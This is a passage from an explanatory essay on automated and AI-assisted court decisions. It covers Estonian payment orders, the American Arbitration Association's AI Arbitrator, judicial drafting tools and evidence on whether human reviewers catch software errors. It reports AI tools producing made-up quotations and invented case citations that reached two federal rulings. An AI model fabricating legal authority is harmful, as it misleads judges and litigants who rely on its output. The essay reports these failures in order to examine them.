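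Kalamees and Sein illustrate the problem with the example of Paul, who rents a Tesla for four days at €199 a day. The contract imposes a penalty for exceeding the speed limit by more than 40 km/h, set at €100 plus €10 for each km/h over the limit. The car records Paul driving at 111 km/h where the limit is 70, and the company claims €796 in rent and a €510 penalty. Kalamees and Sein consider the penalty unreasonably high and the term invalid, so a judge in an ordinary lawsuit would refuse that part of the claim. The penalty claim passes in the payment-order procedure because the formal test is whether the additions exceed the main debt, and €510 is less than €796.

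A program can apply some consumer protections. Under Estonian law, a payment order is refused if the contract's late-payment interest rate is more than three times the statutory rate, and Germany's exclusion of expensive consumer credit also depends on comparing two numbers. The fairness of Paul's penalty, however, depends on the seriousness of the breach, the company's interest in preventing it and the parties' economic positions, which nobody has reduced to a number on a form.

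The EU Court of Justice has dealt with this gap in a series of cases, and its demands on national courts have grown.

In *Banco Español de Crédito* (2012), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a contract term on interest for late payment. It held that a court must be able to assess such a term on its own initiative at any stage of a payment-order case, even if the consumer has not objected, once the court has the necessary law and facts. Kalamees and Sein point out that the judgment allows courts to make this assessment but does not require them to.

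*Finanmadrid* (2016) held that national rules are incompatible with the directive if neither the court handling the payment order nor the court enforcing it can examine the contract's terms. A national system can choose the stage at which a court examines them, but it must allow this at some stage.

Two disputes involving the Polish lender Profi Credit concerned what happens when the court has no contract to examine. Borrowers had signed promissory notes with the amount left blank, and the lender later filled in the sum and took the note to court. In 2018 the Court of Justice accepted that a consumer's right to object could give enough protection, but not under the Polish rules, which gave borrowers two weeks to object and required them to supply reasons and evidence and pay three-quarters of the court fee. In 2019 the Court held that a judge with serious doubts about the terms must be able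 to demand the contract without waiting for an objection.

In *Bondora*, decided in December 2019, an Estonian lender applied to two Spanish courts for European payment orders, which are issued under an EU version of the procedure for cross-border claims. When the courts asked for the loan agreements, the lender refused, arguing that the EU regulation did not require creditors to file any documents. The Court of Justice held that the Spanish courts could ask for the agreements to check their terms, and this time it did not mention serious doubts as a condition. Some commentators think that courts may even be obliged to ask. Kalamees and Sein accept that the judgment can be read that way but do not think it settles the question, and they are cautious about applying the judgment to purely national procedures.

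These rulings require a court that can refuse an unfair claim and obtain the contract, but they do not require a judge to make every payment order. In *EOS KSI Slovensko* (2018), the Court of Justice accepted orders made by court officials, as long as a judge could examine the contract's terms later, either after an objection or at enforcement, and objecting was not so hard that consumers would give up. The same reasoning could arguably extend to orders made by software, though the case was about human officials.

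Kalamees and Sein judged the Estonian procedure partly adequate by that standard. An assistant judge who notices a doubtful term can pass the file to a judge, which satisfies the rulings of 2012 and 2016. But assistant judges seldom do so, and the code did not give the court the power, required by the second Profi Credit ruling, to demand the contract. Even that power would help only a little, because a court can hardly develop serious doubts about a contract it has never seen, and creditors almost never send one. A business with a dubious term therefore has good reason to prefer payment orders to lawsuits.

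Kalamees and Sein conclude that the procedure is "certainly not just a post office duty" and that courts should examine these claims more closely rather than hand them over to AI. Full automation would remove the only official who might notice something odd in the creditor's description. That loss may be small, because assistant judges rarely refer cases. Requiring creditors to upload the contract would probably protect consumers more than keeping a human who sees the same form as the software, but someone would then have to read the contract.

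### Why Estonian courts stopped orders for consumer credit

Estonian judges later reached a similar conclusion about consumer credit claims. ERR News' *Estonian courts stop processing expedited payment orders in payday loan cases* reports that the courts and the payment-order department agreed to stop processing these claims for the time being. More than 80,000 people in Estonia have consumer credit debts, according to the same article.

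The reason was the law on responsible lending. A lender must make sure that the borrower can repay, and a court hearing a consumer credit case must check that the lender did so. Kai Härmand, who heads the civil division of Harju District Court, said that a judge in an ordinary case compares the facts with the evidence, but cannot do this in a procedure without evidence. Härmand said that lenders were giving loans to people who should not have had them, and that by processing the claims "we're just creating more debtors".

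Maris Juha, another judge of the same court, said that in her daily work she sees some small lenders defend a loan to an insolvent customer on the ground that the monthly payment was less than half the customer's income. Some check income only with the tax authority and pay out within minutes. When the borrower falls behind, a refinancing loan combines everything owed, and interest and penalties then run on the total. Eventually a collection agency takes the debt to court.

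The failure lay in the application form, not the software. The form omitted the fact needed to identify a loan as unlawful, so every order could have matched its application perfectly and still have enforced an unlawful loan. A human who saw only the form could not have identified these loans either. The judges who raised the alarm knew about the lending from ordinary lawsuits, where they had seen the evidence.

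Stopping the orders also has drawbacks. ERR News' *Suspension of payment order processing challenges quick loan business model* quotes Argo Virkebau, whose company owns a collection agency. He expected ten times as much work and possibly years of delay. He said debtors would still owe the money and would end up paying the fees for a lawsuit, which are about 20 times higher than those for a payment order. Jonna Pechter, the head of a bank that specialises in loans, predicted that borrowers could challenge many quick loans in court and that lenders might then recover only the principal.

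Both may be right, but about different debtors. Someone with a lawful loan and no defence now faces a larger bill for the same result, while a debtor whose loan is unlawful may escape years of interest, which could be worth far more than the extra fees. The old procedure provided no way to distinguish between these cases.

The justice minister, Liisa Pakosta, said the government was reforming the system so that lenders could not collect loans they had issued improperly. The plans include a credit register and the use of AI to screen loan applicants, but the AI would not decide court cases.

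### Is an automatic order a judgment?

A payment order can be understood as a formal demand for money or as a judgment. Most objections to machine judges do not apply to software that only issues demands. But if the orders are judgments, courts have let software issue judgments for more than forty years. The classification has legal consequences in Estonia, where the constitution provides that only courts administer justice.

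The Estonian Supreme Court came close to answering this question in a case about a debtor who lived in Finland. A finance company claimed €950 plus interest, and an assistant judge made the proposal for payment. The debtor's objection had to reach the court by 29 July 2013. She posted it in Finland, by her account within the deadline, but it arrived on 31 July. The court invited her to apply for an extension, which involved paying a security, but she argued instead that Estonian courts had no jurisdiction over her. In November the assistant judge ordered her to pay about €1,222 plus further interest. A judge and then an appeal court rejected her appeal without giving reasons, and the law did not allow a further appeal.

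In the case decided in the Estonian Supreme Court's *Constitutional judgment 3-2-1-75-14* (2015), judges of the civil chamber doubted whether the payment order procedure was administration of justice. If it was, they also doubted whether the constitution let an assistant judge carry it out, since assistant judges do not have a judge's guarantees of independence. They referred the case to the full court. The majority described a payment order as a final decision about a person's property rights. Yet they upheld the ban on a further appeal, partly because the debtor could have prevented the order by objecting, without giving reasons, and would then have had a full trial with all the usual appeals. The majority dismissed her appeal on that ground and did not rule on whether an assistant judge may make such orders.

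Six of the nineteen judges dissented, and a seventh joined most of their opinion. They objected that the woman had lost her money without a reasoned decision from any court. They also called it arbitrary for the majority to presume that the lower courts had considered her argument about jurisdiction, since nobody could know whether they had when they gave no reasons.

Issuing these orders is arguably not judging. The court does not examine whether the debt exists, and the German order includes an express notice to that effect. The court has only one party's account, so it does not have to choose between competing ones. If the debtor does not respond, that decides the outcome, and a debtor who wants a judge can get one by returning a form. The procedure also omits the step that would require legal judgment, the legal test that German courts apply before an ordinary default judgment.

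The opposite view is based on the order's effects. After the deadline, the creditor can have the state enforce the order against the debtor's property, just as after a trial. A private company could send out demands and count the replies, but it could not make the demands enforceable. The EU cases also make little sense if the court only passes on the creditor's demand, because under them a court can refuse to issue an order when the underlying contract is unfair.

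The first view better describes how a court produces a payment order, and the second better describes what the order does. A payment order has the effect of a judgment although nobody has judged the claim. This was already true when clerks did the work by hand, and it is also true of an English default judgment for a fixed sum. Automation makes such orders cheaper and faster, and data protection law has separate rules for decisions made solely by machine. But the court can skip examining the claim for the same basic reason as before automation, which is that the debtor has had a fair chance to demand an examination.

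The procedure protects debtors only if they have a real chance to object. They lack that chance if the letter does not arrive, if objecting is expensive, or if they do not know they have a defence, as is presumably true of many borrowers with unlawful loans. Small differences in the rules can also decide a case. The Finnish resident's objection reached the Estonian court two days late, but the court did not issue its payment order until three and a half months afterwards. Her objection would have been in time under the German rule, which accepts objections until the court issues the enforcement order.

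## Judgments and awards drafted by AI and signed by a human

The American Arbitration Association, a not-for-profit organisation that has administered private disputes since 1926, now offers software that, unlike a payment-order program, has to choose between two accounts of what happened. Its AI Arbitrator reads what both sides have filed, assesses each claim and drafts a complete decision, which a human arbitrator may change and must sign. This makes it human-in-the-loop by Fink's definition and puts it in the stricter version of level two on Deputat's scale, which requires approval.

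The AI Arbitrator is used in arbitration, where the parties agree that a private person will decide their dispute instead of a judge, and courts will usually enforce the decision, known as an award. Both parties must also agree to use the software. Experience with it is therefore weak evidence about people sued by a creditor in a public court, but the AI Arbitrator is a working example of software that drafts the whole decision, and its rules are public.

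### Which disputes qualify

The association opened the service on 3 November 2025 for construction disputes between two parties (AAA-ICDR, 2025). The arbitrator decides these cases from documents alone, without a hearing. The law firm Mayer Brown points out that this excludes any case that depends on whether a witness is telling the truth (*AI Arbitrators Have Now Arrived (At Least in Some Cases)!*, 2025).

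The American Arbitration Association has since added commercial cases, according to its *AI Arbitrator* page. In July 2026, the platform still handled only claims for money and did not offer binding arbitration in California, according to the association's *Release Notes*. The association expects to move eventually into consumer and employment disputes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026). In those disputes one side has often written the contract, so the other side's agreement means less.

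According to an earlier announcement by AAA-ICDR (2025), the software was trained on more than 1,500 construction awards and refined with examples that experts had labelled. It also uses a library of legal prompts, which are prepared instructions for a language model. QuantumBlack, the AI division of the consultancy McKinsey, helped build the software. Albert Bates and Zach Torres-Fowler, two lawyers writing in Law360 (2025), put the training material at about 1,400 cases that arbitrators decided on documents alone, without witnesses. They consider such a collection unusual and expected a shortage of similar ones to make expansion difficult. The association nevertheless opened the service to commercial cases within a year.

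### From filing to signature

The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), in force since 18 February 2026, fix the deadlines and the powers of the human arbitrator. Together with the association's description of the software, they give this sequence:

1. **Agreement.** The claimant files online, agrees to the process and pays $2,500, which covers the human arbitrator's pay. The other party has 10 business days to agree. If it refuses, the claimant gets the money back, and a case with an existing agreement to use the association's arbitration goes to its ordinary procedure.
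2. **Documents.** The claimant uploads its arguments, evidence and legal authorities, the respondent answers, and the claimant may reply. Each has 10 business days. A respondent who has agreed but then files nothing does not stop the case.
3. **The parties' check.** The software summarises each party's claims, exhibits and legal sources, and the party confirms or corrects the result. It then produces a summary of the whole case, with a timeline and a list of key issues, and the parties can comment on these for the human arbitrator.
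4. **The issues.** The human arbitrator reviews and edits the software's account of the key issues. The software then analyses each issue, and the arbitrator gives feedback on the analysis.
5. **The draft.** The software drafts an award with brief reasons and references to the documents. The draft can include damages, lawyers' fees and the division of costs.
6. **Revision and signature.** The arbitrator may approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft, and then signs the award. It is due five business days after the deadline for the parties' comments.

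The software also chooses the human arbitrator from the association's list, which is odd because the reviewer is supposed to be independent of the software. However, the association removes an arbitrator if a party objects on grounds such as bias.

The American Arbitration Association's texts differ on how much its AI Arbitrator decides. The association says on its website that the tool "does not make case decisions on its own" and works mainly by analysing and summarising. Under its rules, however, the parties consent to the AI Arbitrator making a "preliminary decision", which the human arbitrator then reviews, revises as needed, validates and finalises. An earlier version of the rules had the human "reviewing, validating, and finalizing" the decision and did not mention revision. The new wording makes the arbitrator's power to disagree clearer, but in both versions the AI makes a decision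 before the human reviews it.

### Savings, use and revisions

The American Arbitration Association advertises cost savings of 35–45% and decisions 20–25% sooner. Its *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* gave the same figure for speed in October 2025, before the launch, and attributed it to early testing. *International Arbitration* (2026), by the law firm Akin Gump, reports a more ambitious projection, with a typical case taking 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75. That is a time saving of 50% at the lower ends of these ranges and 40% at the upper ends, or about twice the advertised one.

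The deadlines make the projection look optimistic. If each side uses all its time, the four stages up to the claimant's reply take 40 business days and the award another five, for a total of nine weeks without the parties' check. The software brings later deadlines forward when a stage finishes early, so a case can take 30 days if the parties work quickly. Much of the wait in a documents-only case is for the parties to write their arguments, and drafting the award faster with AI doesn't shorten that part.

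Few parties seem to have used the service in its first months. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that it had not yet produced an award in March 2026. The law firm attributes this partly to the need for both sides to agree. A party that expects to lose, or wants to pay later, has little reason to agree to a faster procedure. By comparison, businesses filed almost 12,000 cases against each other with the American Arbitration Association in 2025, according to its *2025 AAA Annual Report*. At least at first, the advertised savings therefore came from tests rather than from awards in real disputes.

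The $2,500 fee also limits how much the service can help with the problems of civil courts. It would exceed the whole gearbox bill and is close to the average value of a newly registered English judgment. Most of a court's caseload consists of debts too small to justify the fee.

How often the human arbitrators change the drafts would be more informative than the savings. AAA-ICDR's *Practical Exposure to AI* (2026), a set of slides for a meeting in New York, describes testing the system on completed cases before launch and using arbitrators' edits as a continuing check. The standard is "human parity", meaning that the software has to do as well as human arbitrators but does not have to be perfect. The slides do not give a revision rate, and even a published rate would be hard to interpret alone, because a low one could mean that the drafts are good or that the arbitrators are not reading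 them carefully. To tell the difference, the association could ask other arbitrators to decide a sample of the same cases without seeing the drafts.

The release notes describe two faults in the process. The arbitrator is supposed to give feedback on the key issues before moving on to the amounts, but until the July 2026 update, a fault let arbitrators skip that step. Another fault let the software use its analysis of the issues to work out the award before the analysis was complete. The association fixed both faults, and neither necessarily led to a wrong award, but they show that a review step built into software can fail when the software does.

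The American Arbitration Association also sells the Resolution Simulator, a version of the technology with no human decision-maker. It takes one party's documents and returns a simulated decision for planning or settlement talks. In *The AAA AI Arbitrator*, the association warns readers not to confuse the simulator with the AI arbitrator, because the simulated decision is not binding.

### What the arbitrator's signature does

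A signature makes the human arbitrator responsible for the award and helps make it enforceable. Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, told Bloomberg Government that the enforceability of a purely machine-made award in the United States would be questionable if no human signed off on it. For cross-border awards, Akin Gump notes that the main treaty on enforcement covers awards "made by arbitrators". The firm thinks human review may reduce the risk of a challenge based on this wording, but not remove it.

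It is less clear whether the signature is enough when the software has done most of the work. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, which did not involve the AI Arbitrator, a consumer accused one of the association's arbitrators of using ChatGPT to decide his dispute with a video game company. A federal court in California dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction in December 2025, so it did not decide how much an arbitrator may rely on AI. A Canadian court has since set aside an award for relying too heavily on AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone could detect such reliance if the award contained no obvious mistakes, such as invented cases.

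That question is difficult because a signed award looks the same whether the arbitrator spent two days on the documents or ten minutes on the draft. She may rewrite the whole draft, and the association's rules require her to act diligently, but they do not expressly require her to open each exhibit. The savings also depend partly on her doing less work than she would without the software.

### Drafting tools in civil courts

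Courts have mostly given AI a smaller role. *How Do Judges Use Large Language Models?* (2024), by John Zhuang Liu and Xueyao Li, describes a court in Shenzhen, in southern China, where the judge makes a provisional decision before a language model writes the reasons. The judge gives the model the case material and that decision, then revises its draft before issuing the judgment. Shenzhen's intermediate court launched a system in June 2024 that covers 85 steps of a case, from filing to drafting. Under a 2022 opinion of China's Supreme People's Court, judges may use AI output only as a reference and remain responsible for the decision.

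This order protects the judge's choice of outcome better than the AI Arbitrator's does, but it may remove a check on that choice. A judge who writes her own reasons sometimes finds that she cannot justify the result she had in mind, and changes it. A language model can justify almost any result, so a judge who has it write the reasons may not discover that her result is hard to justify. Liu and Li raise a similar concern, that the drafts may reinforce what the judge already believed.

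German courts built their best-known tools for mass claims, in which thousands of people bring nearly the same case. The Higher Regional Court in Stuttgart developed OLGA with IBM for appeals by diesel car owners suing manufacturers over emissions. OLGA extracts details such as the car's model and engine type from the judgment under appeal and the parties' written arguments, then groups similar cases. It does not propose who should win. The judge must still decide each appeal and issue the judgment, but can deal with similar cases together and reuse wording that fits them.

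Frauke, which the Frankfurt local court tested on passengers' claims against airlines, goes a step further towards drafting. The software extracts facts such as the flight number and the length of the delay from the passenger's claim and the airline's defence. Once the judge has chosen the result, Frauke assembles a draft from passages that judges wrote for earlier cases, and the judge checks and signs it. Since the wording comes from judges, Frauke is less likely than a language model to invent a legal rule, but it can still insert a standard passage that doesn't fit, such as a paragraph about bad weather when the airline gave a more unusual excuse.

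In the United States, the Michigan Supreme Court arranged in 2025 to use Learned Hand, an AI product designed for judges. It uses the parties' arguments and the case record to produce summaries, research memos and draft text, none of which has any effect until the court adopts it. Interim guidance for the federal courts, also from 2025, warns judges against delegating the decision itself to AI and tells users to verify AI output. Two federal judges had withdrawn AI-assisted orders that summer because of errors, and later explained that the orders had been issued before their chambers' normal review.

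American judges have long signed opinions drafted by their law clerks, so defenders of AI drafting can fairly ask how it differs. One difference is that a judge often tells the clerk the result before the clerk starts writing. The judge can also ask why the draft doesn't mention a document, and the clerk may remember leaving it out. A language model will also give a reason if asked, but it may not be the actual reason for the omission.

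Abu Dhabi has announced a more comprehensive system. Its judicial department began operating the first phase of an AI platform in September 2026. Emarat Al Youm's *«قضاء أبوظبي» تبدأ التشغيل الفعلي للمرحلة الأولى من منصة الذكاء الاصطناعي القضائية* (2026) describes the platform as operating under full human supervision and verification. The platform's judicial assistant started in the public prosecution and the criminal courts, so it does not yet provide evidence about civil judgments.

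### Before the draft, on the draft and at signature

A human can change the result at three points in these procedures, and each takes more effort than the last. In the gearbox case, €600 depends on whether the judge notices the customer's message asking for a repair.

Before the draft is written, she can correct the mistake in one line. With a system like Shenzhen's or Frauke, she chooses the outcome at this point, so she has a reason to look at the evidence while the question is still open. The AI Arbitrator gives the arbitrator a weaker opportunity to do this. She edits the list of key issues and can add whether the customer gave the garage a chance to do the repair. But the software proposes the list, and a missing issue is harder to notice than a badly worded one.

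Once the draft exists, she has to find the mistake inside a finished argument, and every document it cites may support that argument. References to the record help her check what the draft includes, but they don't lead her to a message the software overlooked. If she finds the mistake, she also has more to change, because the reasons, the sum and possibly the costs all depend on the same finding. The association's rules let her make those changes, and Spanish law likewise gives a court's AI draft no effect until the judge validates it.

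An arbitrator can still refuse to sign an award drafted by AI, but doing so means reopening a case that looks complete when the deadline is close. The signature is therefore useful mainly for establishing who is responsible and for preventing an award that nobody has approved. It helps correct mistakes only if the arbitrator has already found them.

### What the parties can see that the signer cannot

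The AI Arbitrator has the parties check the software's summaries before any award exists, which may be the most useful part of its design for courts to copy. AAA-ICDR calls the parties the "first level of human oversight". They know things the arbitrator does not. The customer knows that he asked for a repair, so if the summary of his case leaves that out, he can notice without comparing forty messages with half a page of text. He also has €600 at stake and only this one case to check, whereas a judge may have thirty drafts to review that morning.

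His correction helps the arbitrator even if the software does not use it. She receives the parties' comments with the analysis, so she learns where the software may have misread the file. Without them, she would have to guess which parts of a fluent summary to doubt. Mayer Brown adds that parties often feel a judge or arbitrator did not understand their evidence or arguments, and that this step lets them find out whether the software has misread them.

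For example, one fault the association listed in July 2026 is that the page with the highlights of the case may sometimes wrongly indicate that the claimant submitted no position statement. A claimant who saw this would know it was false, but an arbitrator might accept it as fact. The association asks users who encounter the problem to contact it so that it can confirm the arbitrator has all the relevant material.

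The check depends on the parties reading the summary and understanding what matters legally. A customer without a lawyer might accept a summary that described his complaint about the noise in detail, without realising that the request for a repair was worth €600. Parties who file nothing, like most defendants in debt cases, would give the software no defence to summarise. A court that copied the procedure would have to decide whether silence counted as approval.

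The parties also cannot check the later stages, because they see neither the software's analysis of the key issues nor the draft award. Suppose the customer confirms a summary that includes his message, but the draft then wrongly treats the garage's refusal as irrelevant. Only the arbitrator can catch that mistake. If she misses it, the customer will first learn of it from the signed award, and the association's rules then let her correct only clerical, typographical and calculation errors.

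## Whether human review catches the machine's errors

The case for assisted decisions depends on judges noticing when the software is wrong. A court whose judges usually notice can use a mediocre drafting tool and still give good judgments. If judges rarely notice, the customer in the gearbox case pays €1,900 with or without a judge, and the judge's signature mainly makes it harder to see that the mistake came from the software.

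Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even against contrary evidence. Psychologists first studied it in aviation, and researchers have since looked for it in healthcare, the military and bail decisions. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* quotes a 2012 review of 74 papers that called it "a fairly robust and generic effect". The article also mentions the opposite fault, disuse, in which people ignore a system that would have helped them. A judge can therefore also do harm by trusting a good AI draft too little.

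### Why a judge in the loop could be worse than none

Critics of AI-assisted judging often say that judges will approve the software's recommendations without properly checking them. Some legal scholars argue that this would be worse than openly letting the software decide.

One concern about human review is that it creates false trust, because people feel safer when a human takes part in a decision, even if the human does very little. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) asked 7,651 participants about decisions made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who had seen an algorithm's recommendation. Participants thought the algorithm was less fair than the human. Adding a human reviewer closed that gap overall, even when the reviewer did little checking, although the effect was weaker in some groups. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*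 finds strong evidence that a human reviewer makes people more willing to adopt AI, but only limited evidence that the reviewer reduces its risks.

People also get worse at spotting rare mistakes the longer they watch for them. The decline is faster when the system seems capable, and greatest when they have other work besides monitoring, as a judge with a day of hearings does. In some studies of automation, people looked directly at information that contradicted the system and failed to take it in. Mistakes are hardest for people to spot in tasks they are bad at themselves, which are often the tasks courts most want software to do.

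Judges may also gradually lose the skill they need to check the machine's work. A judge who no longer writes judgments from scratch gets less practice at finding the weak point in a case. The evidence for this kind of decline comes mostly from pilots, drivers and doctors, so applying it to judges is an inference.

Finally, a court that expects judges to catch mistakes may test its software less strictly than it would test software that issued judgments alone. The developer also benefits, because the reviewing judge can be blamed when something goes wrong. The court could end up with worse software and a judge who does not really check its output, while the parties believe that somebody has. Openly delegating decisions to software would at least require a law, and lawmakers could demand proof of accuracy first.

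The point about testing is the most persuasive because it holds even if judges are conscientious. But it is a prediction about how courts will choose software, and a court can prove it wrong by requiring a drafting tool to be as accurate as one that decides alone. The points about attention and skill are based on work such as flying, where nobody has to explain each decision to two opposing sides.

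### Reasons, opponents and appeals

Defenders of the assisted model reply that courts have their own checks, since judges must give reasons, parties can contest mistakes and the loser can often appeal. The duty to give reasons disciplines a judge who has to write them herself, but it is the weakest of these checks when an AI draft already supplies them.

The parties are a better check. In the summer of 2025, two American federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, each withdrew an AI-assisted ruling in a civil case after litigants found errors and told the court. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, describes the errors as allegations that did not exist, misstated outcomes of earlier cases and made-up quotations.

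Above the Law's *Judges Admit The Obvious, Concede AI Used For Hallucinated Opinions* reports that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research in Neals's case and a law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity in Wingate's. Both judges described publishing the rulings as a clerical error. According to the letter about the Mississippi order of 20 July, quoted by the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), the draft skipped a review that normally has several levels and includes software that checks citations. Wingate's new precautions include printing out the cases that a draft cites.

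If these explanations are right, the two rulings are poor evidence of how well judges spot errors in drafts they review, because neither draft had been through the normal review. But they show that a court can skip a review it normally requires, and that a reader cannot tell from the ruling that it did. Shira Scheindlin, a former federal judge, told the ABA Journal in *Who or what is to blame* that, even with talented law clerks, "the judge is responsible for the final opinion".

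Nobody knows how common such cases are. The federal courts' administrative office keeps no statistics on judges who withdraw opinions containing invented material, and the known cases are only those that somebody noticed. They also involve the kind of error that is easiest to prove. A lawyer can look up a made-up quotation and find that it does not exist, but a judgment that overlooks the gearbox customer's message may contain no false citation.

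The parties also introduce errors. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) found more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, and the number is growing each year. The researchers inserted mistakes into 1,300 short excerpts from legal briefs and tested whether AI could detect them. GPT-5, as an agent that could look things up, found 84.4% of the errors. But it scored 55.0% on a measure that also penalises false alarms, which implies that about six in ten of its warnings were wrong. A judge who had to investigate every warning might soon start ignoring them. Liu and colleagues add that litigants without subscriptions to commercial legal databases are at a disadvantage in checking citations.

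Appeals can catch some of the remaining errors. An American appeals court, for example, noticed fake cases in a divorce matter. But *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says* points out that someone worn out by a divorce may not have the energy or money to appeal. The article also quotes a warning that such errors may be more frequent in courts with heavy caseloads and a less adversarial process. Debt claims fit that description well, because most defendants never respond, which leaves no opponent to notice errors.

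### Suing a judge who relied on AI

In *Phillips v. Parlade*, a plaintiff in Nevada sued a state judge, alleging that the judge had relied wholly on AI to issue a ruling in the plaintiff's case. American judges are immune from civil liability for their judicial acts, even mistaken or malicious ones. The plaintiff argued that a ruling made without any human thought was not a judicial act, and that the judge had acted without jurisdiction by delegating the whole decision.

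In August 2026, a federal court dismissed a lawsuit against a state judge accused of relying on AI, according to Eugene Volokh, a law professor writing in Reason. Judge Gloria Navarro held that the defendant was immune whether or not she had relied on AI, so the court did not decide whether she had. Navarro reasoned that issuing a ruling is clearly a normal judicial function, that the dispute concerned a case before the defendant, and that the plaintiff did not allege that anything had happened outside the defendant's chambers. Volokh notes that a party can still object to a judge's reliance on AI on appeal in the state courts or in disciplinary proceedings.

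The decision complicates the argument that the judge in the loop is there to take the blame. She may suffer embarrassment or discipline, but under this decision she does not have to compensate the injured party, even if she never reviewed the draft. Only one trial court has decided this, and other courts may disagree. Still, the decision leaves the injured party mainly with an appeal, where showing that the judge's ruling is wrong helps more than showing how she produced it.

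### How good a reviewer has to be

A simple model helps show when review reduces errors. The figures in it are illustrative. Suppose that drafts are wrong at rate *e*. The judge corrects a share *d* of the wrong drafts, but she also spoils a share *f* of the right ones by changing a correct result. The share of final judgments that are wrong is then:

*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The term *e*(1 − *d*) counts the mistakes she misses, and (1 − *e*)*f* counts the mistakes she adds.

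| Wrong drafts (*e*) | Wrong drafts corrected (*d*) | Right drafts spoiled (*f*) | Wrong judgments after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 50% | 1% | 2.96% |
| 4% | 20% | 1% | 4.16% |
| 6% | 50% | 1% | 3.94% |
| 1% | 50% | 1% | 1.49% |

When 4% of drafts are wrong, a judge who catches half the errors makes the court more accurate, while one who catches a fifth makes it slightly less accurate. Catching 24% leaves accuracy unchanged. The 6% row shows the danger of weaker testing. If a court accepts a tool with a 6% error rate because a judge will review its drafts, the result is almost the same as using a 4% tool with no judge.

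In the last row, where only 1% of drafts are wrong, a judge who spoils 1% of the correct drafts must catch 99% of the wrong ones to avoid increasing the total number of errors. As software improves, accuracy alone becomes a weaker reason to review every draft, unless judges also become more reluctant to change correct ones.

The model counts a €5 error and a wrongful eviction as one mistake each, and assumes that every case has a right answer. It also treats *d* and *f* as fixed, although both presumably depend on how much time the judge has and what kind of mistake the draft contains.

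Which errors a judge catches may also depend on what she expects to find. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments with between 605 and 1,345 participants each. Participants overrode an algorithm's advice when other evidence contradicted it, but followed advice more readily when it matched ethnic stereotypes. A judge who believes that customers usually invent complaints to avoid paying might similarly not question a draft that awards the garage €1,900. Reviewers of this kind would repeatedly miss the same mistakes, which would harm the same groups of people each time.

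Judges may also introduce errors into correct drafts. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) discusses an experiment by Klerman and Spamann in which professional judges paid little attention to the law. In an earlier experiment, judges favoured a sympathetic defendant more often than law students did. A judge who decides cases this way could overrule a draft that applied a precedent correctly. Klerman and Spamann define an error as a departure from the law, but someone who thinks judges should sometimes soften a harsh rule might call the same change a correction.

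### What risk scores in criminal courts suggest

Much of the evidence on how judges respond to software comes from American criminal courts, where programs estimate the chance that a defendant will miss a hearing or commit another crime. The judge sees the score and then decides on bail or a sentence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed this research in *Man and Machine* and found that the scores have had at most modest effects on these decisions.

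The best evidence Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite is a randomised field trial with 1,891 cases. Judges who received a program's risk scores followed its recommendation 70% of the time, but they misjudged who would reoffend as often as judges without scores. In a laboratory experiment, participants changed their prediction in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. A study in Virginia found that risk scores influenced judges less over time, whereas growing complacency would be expected to increase their influence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence does not suggest over-reliance, though they want longer studies.

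Overriding the software does not always improve decisions. In a study of 62 judges, some made better decisions than the algorithm, apparently because they used relevant information it lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. Judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of whether a defendant will misbehave.

These findings count against the idea that judges automatically follow machine recommendations, but they apply poorly to written drafts in civil cases. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi deliberately excluded research on document drafting. A risk score is one number next to a file that the judge has to consider anyway, and she can ignore it without extra work. A draft judgment sets out selected facts, the law and a result, and a judge who disagrees with it may have to spend an afternoon rewriting it. Outcomes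 are also easier to check in the criminal studies, since researchers can see whether a released defendant turns up in court, while nobody can observe later whether €1,300 was the right sum for a gearbox.

A 1975 study of bail hearings, cited in the same review, found that judges claimed to weigh many factors but relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. This may be a better guide to how judges will treat AI drafts than the findings on risk scores. Judges can rely heavily on a recommendation from a source they are used to trusting, and they might treat a fluent draft that reads like the work of a good law clerk the same way.

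The American National Center for State Courts ranks these uses the other way round. In its framework, which the R Street Institute reproduces, risk scores are high-risk and drafting opinions is moderate-risk, provided that someone actively verifies the text. That order makes sense if the ranking reflects what the defendant can lose, but drafting would probably rank higher if it reflected how hard the mistakes are to catch.

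### Checking debt claims in Los Angeles

Evidence from civil files is scarcer, but one project tested reviewers on the most common kind of civil judgment. The Superior Court of Los Angeles sends its staff up to 30,000 requests for default judgment in debt cases each year. Its research attorneys spend about four minutes checking each request against more than a dozen legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) re-examined 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. They found that 4% had a defect that should have prevented judgment altogether, such as a debt too old to sue on. The court should have reduced the sum in 10% of the cases and required the creditor to amend its papers first in 32%.

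This sample included 92 requests for default judgment. Six had defects serious enough for refusal, but the court refused none of them on those grounds. No AI was involved, so automation bias cannot explain the misses. Staff who have four minutes to read an average file of about 55 pages can miss serious defects on their own. This baseline matters because the rubber-stamp argument tends to compare a tired judge using AI with a careful judge working alone.

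The researchers then worked with the court to build an assistant based on a language model. For each requirement, the assistant searches the file and extracts relevant quotations or tables. It keeps only passages it can find in the original documents, then recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" with links to those passages. To test it, Worledge and colleagues trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case.

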